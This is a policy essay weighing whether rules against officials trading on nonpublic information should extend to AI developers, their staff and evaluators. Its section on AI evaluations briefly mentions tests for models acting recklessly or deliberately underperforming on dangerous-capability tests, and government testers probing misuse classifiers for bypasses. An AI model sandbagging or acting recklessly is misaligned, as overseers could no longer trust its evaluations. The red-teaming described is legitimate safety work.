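# Rules against officials trading on inside knowledge as a model for limits on AI developers

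## What officials and AI developers know before the public

Governments restrict how officials may use information they learn through their work before the public does. For example, an official who learns that an agency is about to approve a drug may not buy the manufacturer's shares based on that knowledge. AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), their employees and outside testers also learn what a new model can do, how safely it behaves and when it will come out, often weeks before the public does. Whether the reasons for restricting officials also apply to AI developers depends on how similar the two situations are.

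Cheng-Yi Liang was a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale in the United States. In 2011, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, charged him with trading ahead of at least 28 public announcements about drug approvals (Newman and Mathurin, 2021, *STOCK Act Implications on Trading by Legislators*). In one instance, the SEC alleged, he saw the FDA's confidential documents on the drug Viibryd and bought shares in the company behind it, Clinical Data, before the agency announced the drug's approval. A federal court entered a criminal judgment against him in March 2012. An official who trades on an unpublished rule is doing much the same thing.

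Suppose an engineer worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on February 24. In testing, the company found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It published the system card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. An engineer who learned of the finding before then would have had information that mattered to software makers and their shareholders, and she could have bet against the shares of a company whose products were vulnerable. In an actual case, OpenAI, another leading developer, fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to the WIRED report on which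 Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* is based.

### Insider trading in US law

Insider trading is trading on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty, or tipping off someone else who trades on it. Information is nonpublic if the holder has it through a job, contract or office and nobody has made it generally available. It is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to trade. American courts took several decades to work out where the duty comes from.

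Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans "any manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, but it does not state whether silence can be deceptive. A person who buys shares on secret information typically tells no lies and simply doesn't mention what he knows. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), Justice Powell traced the standard answer to a 1961 SEC decision, *Cady, Roberts & Co.* A brokerage firm had sold a company's securities on the basis of undisclosed information from one of the company's directors, who also worked for the brokerage. The SEC decided that a corporate insider must either disclose all the material inside information he has or abstain from trading in his company's shares, which is known as the disclose-or-abstain rule. It reasoned that the insider's relationship with the company gives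 him access to information meant only for a corporate purpose, and that it is unfair for him to take advantage of that information by trading without disclosure.

Most insiders are not entirely free to choose between disclosing what they know and not trading. A director who published his company's secrets so that he could trade would probably wrong the company in some other way, so in practice he has to wait to trade until the company makes its announcement.

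Courts now call the reasoning behind *Cady, Roberts* the classical theory of insider trading. Directors and officers must put the shareholders' welfare before their own, so a director who buys shares from a shareholder while keeping quiet about good news defrauds someone he was supposed to look after. So does a director who sells to an outsider while keeping quiet about bad news, since the sale turns the buyer into a shareholder. Newman and Mathurin add that the theory covers people who temporarily take on such duties and people who receive tips from insiders.

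The classical theory does not cover many people who have confidential information, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to treat them in *Chiarella*. Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer in New York. He handled five announcements of corporate takeover bids, in which blanks or false names replaced the companies' names until the night of the final printing. He deduced the targets from the rest of the text, bought their shares and sold them once the bids became public, making slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts, but the Court reversed the conviction because he was not an insider of the target companies, had received no confidential information from them, and had never dealt with the people who sold him their shares. Justice Powell rejected the appeals court's view that anyone who regularly receives material nonpublic information must disclose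 it before trading. He wrote that a duty arises from a relationship between particular parties, and that a person's ability to get information because of his position in the market is not enough to create one. He also cited with approval a ruling that a bidder may buy a target's shares before announcing its bid.

The Court did not decide whether Chiarella had wronged the bidders whose documents he was helping to print, because the prosecution had not put that theory to the jury. It took up the question 17 years later in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997; text on FindLaw). James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm that was advising Grand Metropolitan, a London company, on a possible bid for the food company Pillsbury. He did no work on the matter. In August and September 1988 he built up about 5,000 Pillsbury shares, at just under $39 each, and 2,500 options on the stock. When Grand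 Metropolitan announced its bid in October, the share price rose to nearly $60, and he made more than $4.3 million.

O'Hagan, like Chiarella, owed no duty to the shareholders on the other side of his trades. The Court held that he could still be guilty because he had deceived his firm and its client. Under this misappropriation theory, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Justice Ginsburg treated a company's confidential information as its property and compared the offense to embezzlement. One odd consequence is that the theory does not apply to someone who has told the source that he intends to trade, as Newman and Mathurin note.

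Neither theory makes it illegal simply to know more than the person on the other side of the trade. Justice Ginsburg accepted that unequal information is inevitable in securities markets. She objected to the misappropriator's advantage because it "stems from contrivance, not luck" and no amount of research or skill could overcome it. An analyst who assembles many unremarkable facts into a valuable conclusion may therefore trade on it. Newman and Mathurin contrast this with *SEC v. Binette* (2010), in which a court held that a defendant may be liable if he pieces together fragments of confidential information from his job. Both theories require a duty, but SEC Rule 14e-3(a) forbids trading on inside information about a takeover bid even if the trader owes no one a duty of confidence. The Court upheld the rule as it applied to O'Hagan, so regulators can drop the duty requirement in a particular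 area if a statute gives them the power.

Liang's case fits the misappropriation theory better than the classical one because he owed a duty to the FDA, not to Clinical Data's shareholders. Whether members of Congress owed a similar duty was open to argument until the STOCK Act of 2012 spelled it out. The engineer who bets against a software company would be in a position similar to Liang's, since he would be betraying Anthropic, the source of his information.

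Another limit of the misappropriation theory is that it covers only trading. At the oral argument in *O'Hagan*, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*, the government's lawyer described a kind of fraud in which a person could profit from the information only by trading or tipping. The Court thought "only" too strong and replaced it with "ordinarily". It added that section 10(b) would not apply if a misappropriator put the information to some other use. This gap is small for takeover bids, since a printer who learns of one can do little with the news except buy shares, but it matters a good deal for AI because early knowledge about a model has many other uses.

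### AI evaluations and early access

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, or place it in a made-up situation, and score what it does. Some evaluations measure ordinary skills such as programming. Others look for dangers by checking whether the model can break into computer systems, helps people with hazardous biology, acts recklessly in pursuit of a goal, or deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous abilities. The blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a typical result from the system card that Anthropic published in November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams with access to the model wrote reports on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. The result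 is concerning but less alarming than it might be, because no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

This knowledge builds up gradually. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model during training and also tests a version without safeguards. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and the company was concerned enough to hold its first 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. So some employees had reason to expect something unusual before there was a finished result to publish or conceal.

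Pre-release access means being able to use or test a model before the public can, and employees usually get it first. This access is valuable apart from anything they learn about the model. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's figure that its staff became on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. They propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use such models and how senior they are, which suggests outsiders know little about this access now. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that, before release, the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

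Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, can also learn about a model before the public does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. An evaluator may therefore have important findings that it isn't free to release.

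Governments test models too. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of the classifiers they use to screen for misuse, so that government testers could look for ways around them. The testers found several, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Government testers are both officials and AI insiders, so their governments' rules for officials already apply to them without any need for analogy.

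Finally, developers give some customers access that others lack. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, Anthropic offered it to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. About 150 organizations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), and the general public had to wait for Fable 5, a model with more safeguards. By November the difference in access was partly one of permissions, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and approved organizations get the version with fewer restrictions.

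### The argument from analogy

The case for treating these people like officials rests on four premises:

1. A position gives its holder knowledge that the public lacks.
2. The holder owes a duty not to exploit that knowledge.
3. Exploiting it takes something from someone.
4. Publishing the information, or abstaining from using it, cures the wrong.

If all four premises are true of officials and justify the restrictions on them, then similar restrictions on AI developers are justified to the extent that the premises are also true of developers. The argument can hold in some cases and not others. It might justify restricting an employee who trades shares but not a company that uses its own unreleased model, or restricting evaluators but not customers.

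The easiest premise to accept is that AI insiders know things the public does not. Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the publication of its system card, which is good evidence for this premise. Rumors don't necessarily remove the insiders' advantage. Newman and Mathurin cite a ruling that information from an insider can still be material and nonpublic when it matches rumors or press reports, because it is more reliable. Similarly, an employee who has seen the release schedule has more reliable information than someone who has read speculation about it.

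It is more doubtful that AI developers and their employees owe a comparable duty. Under *Chiarella*, knowing more than others does not by itself create a duty in US securities law. An AI company's employee owes a duty to her employer, but the employer can presumably waive it, whereas an official's duty is owed to the public. The developer itself produced the information, so it has no source to betray. In that respect it is more like a bidder, who may buy a target's shares before announcing a bid, than the printer in that case.

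Under *O'Hagan*, trading on inside information harms both its source, which loses exclusive use of the information, and investors, who trade at a disadvantage they could not have overcome by effort. It is harder to say who loses when an engineer writes better software with a model that nobody else has. A competitor might reasonably complain that the developer had a head start, but companies often use private technology to get ahead of one another, and the law generally lets them.

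The remedy of disclosing information or abstaining from using it may be the weakest of the four. After a company announces a takeover bid, its insiders can eventually trade like anyone else, but publishing the details of a software flaw before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. Abstaining has drawbacks too, because organizations were given early access to Mythos Preview so that they would use what it found.

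## The rules that bind officials and the reasons for them

American rules against officials profiting from early knowledge are older than the country's securities laws. In 1905 Edwin Holmes, a statistician at the Department of Agriculture, was passing the department's estimates of the cotton crop to speculators before it published them. The estimates moved the price of cotton futures, contracts to buy or sell cotton at a set price on a later date, so anyone who saw the estimates early could trade before the price changed. Holmes reportedly signaled some of the figures by adjusting a window blind. After the scandal, the department prepared its reports behind locked doors.

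Prosecutors had no insider trading law to use, so they charged Holmes and others, including a speculator named Moses Haas, with conspiring to defraud the United States. Haas fought his transfer from New York to Washington for trial, and the Supreme Court decided his case, *Haas v. Henkel*, in 1910. It held that a conspiracy to impair a lawful function of government defrauds the United States even if the government loses no money. One such function was issuing "fair, impartial and reasonably accurate" crop reports at the proper time.

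On this reasoning, the restriction on officials protects the government's work of informing everyone at once. It does not require a duty to other traders, the issue in *Chiarella*, or a theft of property, the issue in *O'Hagan*. A private company that publishes test results usually has no such public function, so this reasoning would apply to it only if a law or contract obliged it to inform the public.

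### Congress and the STOCK Act

The law on members of Congress remained unclear for much longer. Under the misappropriation theory, a trader is liable only if he deceived someone to whom he owed a duty. An FDA chemist has an employer with rules about confidential documents, but a senator has no employer in the ordinary sense, and much of what she learns, such as a colleague's plan to drop a bill, comes without any promise of secrecy. Two law professors disagreed about what this meant for members. Stephen Bainbridge concluded in a 2010 article, *Insider Trading Inside the Beltway*, that courts were unlikely to hold them liable under existing law. Donna Nagy argued in 2011 that they already owed the public a duty because they hold office in trust. That November, *60 Minutes* reported on lawmakers' trades, and Congress passed a law within five months.

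In *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials*, the Congressional Research Service maintains that members of Congress never had an exemption from insider trading law and that the new statute corrected a public impression that they did. That is true, but a trader without an exemption may still not be liable. Vincent Chiarella had no exemption, and he won because the prosecution had not shown that he owed a duty to the people he traded with.

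The *STOCK Act* (2012) declares that members of the U.S. Congress and their staff owe "a duty arising from a relationship of trust and confidence" to Congress, the US government and the citizens of the United States with respect to material nonpublic information they get from their positions. A parallel provision covers judges, court staff and executive-branch employees, including the president and vice president, who owe the duty to the government and to citizens. Including citizens may matter because it is hard to see who could waive the duty on behalf of all of them.

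The declared duty is also narrow in that it exists "solely for purposes of the insider trading prohibitions" in securities law. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress told its ethics committees to make clear that members and staff may not use nonpublic information from their positions "as a means for making a private profit". It told the executive branch's ethics office and the governing body of the federal courts to do the same. That wording seems to cover a member who buys land along the route of an unannounced highway, although land is not a security. The Congressional Research Service reads the restrictions as also covering an official who passes information to someone else so that person can profit.

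The Act also requires members of Congress and senior officials to report a transaction within 30 days of being notified of it, and no more than 45 days after it takes place. According to the Congressional Research Service, this covers securities transactions of more than $1,000, including those of spouses and dependent children, but not widely held investment funds. The standard penalty for a late report is $200. The reports let journalists and investigators check officials' trades, though a report that appears six weeks after a trade is too late to help the person on the other side of it.

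The original Act would have put the financial disclosures of nearly 30,000 federal employees online. Some of them sued, and the National Academy of Public Administration concluded in a study that online posting "does little to help detect conflicts of interest and insider trading" and could harm agencies and their staff. In April 2013 Congress limited the requirement to members, candidates, the president, the vice president and the most senior appointees. Other officials still file reports with their ethics offices. A proposal that AI company employees disclose their investments would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form, since those employees have not chosen public service.

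### Executive staff and commodity markets

Executive-branch employees work under a broader rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) begins its list of ethical principles for them with "public service is a public trust". Under 5 CFR 2635.703, employees may not use nonpublic information in a financial transaction. They also may not allow its improper use to further their own or someone else's private interest, whether by giving advice or by knowingly disclosing the information without authority.

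In one of the official examples that accompany the rule, an employee evaluating bids for a construction contract may not tell a friend at one bidder what a competitor has offered. In another, an Army Corps of Engineers employee who is active in an environmental group may not give the group or a reporter nonpublic plans for a dam unless the agency's procedures allow it. The rule applies to the second employee even though he makes no money and may believe he is serving the public.

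Of the existing rules for officials, 2635.703 is the most useful model for AI, where early knowledge has many uses other than trading. It has two limits. First, an employee who breaks it faces discipline at work but commits a crime only if he also breaks some other law. Second, it restricts the employee, not the agency. The FDA may use its own confidential files to do its job. Similarly, a rule copied from 2635.703 would restrict a developer's engineers, but not necessarily what the developer does with its own models.

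Commodity markets needed separate treatment because trading on private knowledge is part of their purpose. A grain company that knows its own harvest is poor can use futures to protect itself before anyone else finds out. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, has accepted that they let hedgers use nonpublic information in this way, according to a statement quoted by FIA (2019), a futures industry trade association. NYU's *Insider Trading in Commodities Markets* explains that the CFTC once had only limited authority over the misuse of such information. The old prohibitions applied mainly to the staff of regulators and exchanges.

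In 2010 Congress extended the rules against officials trading on inside knowledge in section 746 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that followed the 2008 crisis. The section is known as the "Eddie Murphy rule", after an actor in the 1983 film *Trading Places*, whose plot centers on a stolen government report about the orange crop. It forbids federal employees to use nonpublic information from their jobs for personal gain in futures, options or swaps, a broad class of contracts whose payments depend on some price or event. It also forbids them to pass the information on for such use, and forbids anyone to steal it from the government and trade on it. The STOCK Act extended the section to members of Congress, judges and their staff.

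In commodity markets, then, the law restricts a company that trades on its own information less than an official who trades on the government's. This complicates the analogy between officials and developers. A developer that hedges against a delay to its own model looks more like the grain company than like Holmes, but an employee who secretly makes the same trade for himself looks more like Holmes.

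### Enforcement

Prosecutors have had the most success against officials who had access to particular documents and left a record of their trades. Liang, the FDA chemist, traded through accounts in other people's names, including his mother's, and made more than $3.7 million. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison a month before the STOCK Act became law, so his conviction rested on the duty he already owed his agency.

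Members of Congress have been harder to pursue. In early 2020, senators received private briefings on the new coronavirus. On February 13, Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold between $628,000 and $1.7 million of stock in 33 transactions, a week before the market began to collapse. The Justice Department investigated Burr and three other senators, Kelly Loeffler, Dianne Feinstein and James Inhofe. It closed the other three inquiries in May 2020 and Burr's in January 2021, without charging anyone.

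Burr said he had relied on public news reports. To disprove this, a prosecutor would have to show what he had learned privately and that it was important enough to affect stock prices when the virus was already widely reported. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause makes this harder by limiting the use of a member's legislative acts as evidence. The STOCK Act made clear that members have a duty not to trade on inside information, but it did not solve these problems of proof. Representative Chris Collins went to prison for insider trading, but the ordinary rules for corporate insiders covered his case because he had tipped off his son about a failed drug trial that he knew of as a director of the company.

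In the newest case, a soldier is charged with using classified information to bet on a prediction market, where people buy event contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Gannon Ken Van Dyke began helping around December 8, 2025, to plan the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. He opened an account on Polymarket around December 26, then made roughly 13 bets, all on events such as Maduro's removal or the arrival of US forces in Venezuela by January 31. US forces captured Maduro on January 3, and Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881 on stakes of about $33,000.

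The indictment, which the Justice Department unsealed on April 23, 2026, has three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. Meister, Griswold and colleagues (2026), in *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier*, note that neither agency had previously charged anyone with insider trading on a prediction market or used the Eddie Murphy rule, which was then almost 16 years old.

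Sidley's *White Collar Defense and Investigations Update* (2026) points out that the commodities charges assume that an event contract is a swap. The statutory definition of a swap includes contracts that pay out on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. At an October hearing described in Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026), Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the bets were simply gambling and that Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect. Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil. In her view, the "core criminality" alleged was an official's use of confidential or classified information, and "the swap is just part of it". Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026) reports that the swap question was still open when the trial began.

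Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection started on December 7, 2026, for a trial that should last less than two weeks. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that the defense will probably argue that he could have relied on public information, as Burr said he had, and that the military's policy on such bets was unclear. His lawyers have also disputed that New York is the right place to try him, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

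Judge Garnett's remark probably describes what most people find wrong with the alleged conduct. But to use the commodities law, the prosecution needed a contract it could call a swap. An official who exploits a secret in a way that involves no security, commodity or swap may have broken only an ethics rule.

### Do members of Congress beat the market?

Much of the demand for stricter rules comes from the belief that lawmakers are unusually successful investors, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, published in 2004 by Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues, used senators' financial disclosures from 1993 to 1998 to construct one portfolio that copied their purchases and another that copied their sales. The purchases beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, or more than 10 points a year, while the stocks that senators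 sold later trailed it by 0.12 points a month. The group's 2011 study of the House, covering 1985 to 2001, found a smaller advantage of about 0.55 points a month for purchases.

Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller reached a very different result in *Capitol Losses* (2013). They reconstructed the whole portfolios of members of both chambers from 2004 to 2008, including stocks that members held without trading. The average member's portfolio trailed the market by 2 to 3 percentage points a year.

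The two results could both be right, since they cover different years and measure different things. A member with a mediocre portfolio could still make a few well-informed trades that his average return would hide. All of these estimates are somewhat rough because members report the value of each trade as a range. But if most members were regularly exploiting secret information, their portfolios would be unlikely to do so badly.

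*"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 working paper by Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou, suggests that lawmakers' average returns may be the wrong measure. It compares lawmakers who became party leaders with similar members who did not. The future leaders' stock picks did about as well as their peers' before promotion, and better by 47 percentage points a year afterward. Comparing returns over time strengthens the design, because people who were simply good investors should have done well before promotion too. However, the estimate depends on a small number of leaders, and I don't expect so large a figure to hold up exactly.

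Wei and Zhou trace the gains partly to information and partly to power. Leaders did better when their party controlled the chamber, and they bought stock in companies that later received more government contracts. They also sold stock before regulatory action. A leader who buys shares in a company and then helps it win contracts may not need any secret information to profit. Banning ownership of the shares would prevent that conduct, which a ban on misusing information would not cover.

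### Bans on misuse and bans on ownership

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, moved from the first kind of rule toward the second after a scandal. Disclosures in 2021 showed that Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, who led its regional banks in Dallas and Boston, had traded actively during 2020, when the Fed was intervening heavily in financial markets. Both announced their departures that September. The Fed's inspector general later found no violation of insider trading law by either man but criticized the appearance their trading created.

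Under rules that the Fed adopted in February 2022, its policymakers and senior staff may not buy individual stocks or funds that invest in a single industry, or hold individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or derivatives. For most other investments, they must give 45 days' notice, get approval in advance and hold the asset for at least a year. They may not trade during periods of heightened market stress. Enforcers of these rules do not have to establish what an official knew on the day of a trade.

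On July 22, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 232 to 198 for a weaker version for Congress, the Stop Insider Trading Act, which would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual stocks. Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026) reports that members could keep the shares they already own and sell them after giving seven to 14 days' public notice. A violator could owe $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any net gain. Most Democrats opposed the bill. Some wanted a complete ban on owning stocks or one that included the president, and they objected to an unrelated provision on voter identification. The bill went to the Senate with uncertain prospects and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

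The bill's ban on purchases would not have affected Burr, who sold shares. Under its notice requirement, he could have announced his sales on February 13, 2020, and made them on February 20, one day after the market peaked, losing almost nothing by waiting. But the announcement might have alarmed other investors, because he chaired the Intelligence Committee. A notice lets investors know that an official wants to sell, which partly makes up for not knowing why.

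A separate House bill would bar members and their immediate families from betting in prediction markets on government policies, government actions or political outcomes, or on any event that came to the member's attention through congressional service. Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026) reports that a committee approved it by 5 votes to 4 in June 2026. The first three bans depend on the subject of the bet, so they apply whether or not the member has inside knowledge. The last depends on how the member learned of the event, so it would revive some of the old difficulties of proof. Joseph Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed a total ban that would also cover staff and candidates. Bryan Steil, the bill's sponsor, objected that a broader ban could punish members when their teenage children bet on sports. The Senate had already changed its own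 rules in April to bar senators and their aides from trading on prediction markets.

Ownership bans are easier to enforce than misuse bans, but they also restrict people who would never have abused their positions. The burden on an official is moderate, because he can still buy an index fund and he knew about the restrictions when he took the job. An ownership ban would be harder on the many AI company employees who are paid largely in shares of their employer. The Fed's approach would be more practical for their investments in other companies.

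### The reasons for the rules

Supporters of these rules usually begin with breach of trust. The government gives an official information for his job, and he uses it to enrich himself. After the Van Dyke indictment, the CFTC's enforcement director argued that members of the government owe "a duty of trust and confidentiality to the government and the American people" (CFTC, 2026). An employee can betray a private employer in much the same way, which is why O'Hagan and Liang could be guilty under the same theory, but an official also has a duty to the public.

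Another reason is unfairness to the people on the other side of the trade. The CFTC alleges that Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 "Yes" shares in a single contract on Maduro's removal and made more than $404,000 on them. Since a winning share pays one dollar, he must have paid about seven cents for each. Whoever sold to him thought the event was unlikely and had no way of learning what he knew. One of his lawyers asked at the October hearing, "Who does he pay restitution to?" It may well be impossible to match each loss to a person, but his winnings came from somebody. A better objection is that the sellers had chosen to bet on secret government plans and might have lost the same money to a lucky stranger. The unfairness argument has some merit but is somewhat weak by itself, and it applies whether or not the winner holds public office.

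Insider trading may also harm markets as a whole. Dealers who offer to buy and sell shares lose money when the other party knows something they do not. They make up for it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so everyone pays more to trade. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), by Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk, found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had insider trading laws, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. The cost of raising money through shares did not change when a country passed a law, but it fell after the first prosecution. Countries often reform several things at once, so the comparison cannot prove that prosecutions caused the fall, but it suggests that an unenforced rule achieves little, which is discouraging for the STOCK Act.

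The last main reason is that officials who can profit from what they know may start making decisions for the sake of the profit. A regulator might delay an announcement until he has finished buying, and a legislator might support a worse bill because it will move a particular share price. Bainbridge argued that letting legislators trade would create such perverse incentives. Someone in Van Dyke's position had only a small part in deciding when the operation took place, but a senior official with the same bets would have had a financial reason to attack before January 31. I think this is the best reason for treating officials more strictly than other people, because bad public decisions can harm far more people than the trades do.

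### Manne's defense of insider trading

The legal scholar Henry Manne defended insider trading in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He argued that when insiders buy on good news, they push the price toward its correct level before the news comes out. He also argued that long-term investors lose little, because they would mostly have traded at about the same time anyway, and that the profits reward people inside a company for creating valuable innovations, which an ordinary salary does badly.

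Some evidence supports the claim that insider trading carries information into prices. In a 1992 study of illegal trading detected by the SEC, Lisa Meulbroek found that prices moved by an average of 3% on days when insiders traded. Almost half of the rise in a target's share price before a takeover announcement occurred on those days. These findings may hold only for cases large or careless enough for the SEC to notice.

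The argument about rewards is weaker. Insiders can profit from bad news by selling, so a manager could gain from a failure he caused. Anyone who hears the news early can profit, not only the innovators. Insiders also have a reason to delay announcements while they trade. Delay works against the price accuracy Manne wanted, because a public announcement moves the price faster and further than secret trading does.

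The reward argument is especially weak for officials. An entrepreneur who trades on her own discovery has at least created something, but Holmes did not produce the cotton, and Liang's trading profits did not improve the FDA's drug reviews. The government can reward good statisticians or chemists with higher pay, without giving them a reason to keep information secret.

Manne's argument about prices has since been applied to prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop the idea of such markets, has argued that their purpose is to gather information and that insiders often have the best information. A rule that excludes insiders could therefore make the forecasts worse. The argument is stronger here than for shares, because an accurate forecast is the main thing a prediction market offers people who do not trade in it. If employees could bet on whether their company will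 finish a project on time, the odds might be a better guide than the official schedule.

The first of two good replies is that insiders' trades may not reveal much. If Van Dyke paid an average of seven cents a share, the market price still implied roughly a 7% chance of Maduro's removal while he was buying. His trades allegedly earned him more than $400,000 and gave the public very little information. Larger bets would have revealed more, but someone who wants to buy cheaply tries not to move the price.

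The other reply is that some information should stay secret for a while. If Van Dyke's bets had moved the market sharply, they might have warned Maduro's guards. His nondisclosure agreements, as the Justice Department quotes them, forbade him to reveal secrets "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise", and a conspicuous bet is conduct that reveals them. The more accurate insiders make a market about a military operation, the more dangerous it becomes. The same would be true of a market on whether an AI model had found a serious flaw in a particular program. Hanson's argument is stronger for harmless secrets, such as an ordinary release date, and an employer that wants better forecasts could let its staff bet.

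### Which reasons depend on public office

Two reasons for these rules, unfairness to other traders and harm to markets, do not depend on public office, so they apply equally to an AI engineer who buys shares or event contracts. Breach of trust also applies to both officials and engineers, although a private employer can often waive the duty. The protection of public functions, which was the basis for the decision in *Haas v. Henkel*, applies only to government or to people doing its work.

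The rules also help prevent officials from making bad decisions for the sake of a trade, but this reason is difficult to apply to AI developers. Corporate managers can make such decisions too, and shareholders usually bear the losses. The reason is stronger for officials because they can compel people to obey them, and because citizens cannot sell their stake in the government and leave. AI developers do not have that legal power, but some of their decisions, such as whether to release a model despite worrying test results, may affect many people who never agreed to deal with them. To the extent that they do, a developer's employee who has bet on the release date has a conflict of interest much like an official's.

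## Who owes a duty not to use what they learn

In US law, a conflict of interest does not by itself make a trade illegal. The trader must also owe someone a duty not to use the information. People who learn about an AI model early owe duties to different parties, some of whom can release them. For trades in securities, the position is roughly this:

| Person | Owes a duty to | Source of the duty | Who could waive it |
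|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a developer | The developer, and its shareholders if she trades its shares | Employment, confidentiality agreement, company policy | The developer, except for trades in its own shares |
| Executive who trades with the company's consent | The company's shareholders if he trades its shares; otherwise usually nobody | His position | The company has already waived what it can |
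| The developer itself | Its own shareholders, and any partner whose secrets it has agreed to protect | Securities law, contracts | The partner, for its own secrets |
| Outside evaluator | The developer, and for individual staff also their employer | Contract, employment | The developer and the employer |
| Customer with early access | The developer, if the terms of access require it | Contract | The developer |
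| Government tester | The government and its citizens | Statute, ethics rules | Only the legislature |

### Employees

An employee's duty can come from several sources at once, as in the case of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, and within minutes he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another drug company. Using confidential information about one company to trade the securities of another company that the information affects is called shadow trading. The SEC sued him in 2021. According to the law firm Proskauer, the judge told jurors that they could find a breach of duty on any of three bases: Medivation's insider trading policy, a confidentiality agreement he had signed, or the general duty of an employee whose employer entrusts him with secrets. The jury found him liable in a little over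 two hours.

An AI engineer who bets against a software company would probably face all three arguments, but the wording of the documents may matter. Medivation's policy banned employees from using inside information to trade the shares of "another publicly-traded company", followed by the word "including" and a list of companies such as collaborators, customers and competitors. Panuwat says the list is complete and that Incyte, whose drugs treated different cancers, is not on it. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025) quotes his argument that the policy permitted his trades, "meaning there was no duty not to trade". The trial judge thought "including" introduced examples.

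An appeals court heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch". He also asked whether a written policy would override an employee's general duty, and the SEC replied that the court did not need to decide. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more skeptical of Panuwat and suggested the SEC would still win if there was any evidence that the two companies were competitors.

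If a written policy does override the general duty, a developer could accidentally release its staff from it. A policy that covered only partners and competitors might omit a software maker whose product contained a flaw found by the developer's model. Goodwin's *Year Two of Filing Insider Trading Policies* (2026) reports a 31% adoption rate for shadow trading restrictions in the technology sector, higher than in most other sectors. Many other companies had vague policies that only advised employees to take care when trading in companies that their confidential information might affect.

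In *Substitutes for Insider Trading*, Ayres and Bankman (2001) describe two rules courts could apply when an employer hasn't said whether employees may trade on what they learn at work. The stricter rule requires an employee to get permission for any trade that uses material nonpublic information from her job, and the looser one requires it only for trades that could harm her employer. They found the case law ambiguous because most of the cases involved purchases of stock in takeover targets, which could harm the employer by raising the price it or its client had to pay.

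An AI engineer who bets against a company whose software has an unrepaired flaw would probably break either of these rules, because the bet could alert attackers and lead software makers to stop trusting her employer. But suppose she bets against a translation company because her employer's next model will translate better. This trade would do little obvious harm to her employer, so the looser rule might permit it. The stricter rule seems more sensible, because an employer cannot judge the harm from a trade it doesn't know about. An employer can also enforce its own rules without going to court, as OpenAI did when it dismissed an employee over his prediction-market bets.

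### Trading with the company's consent

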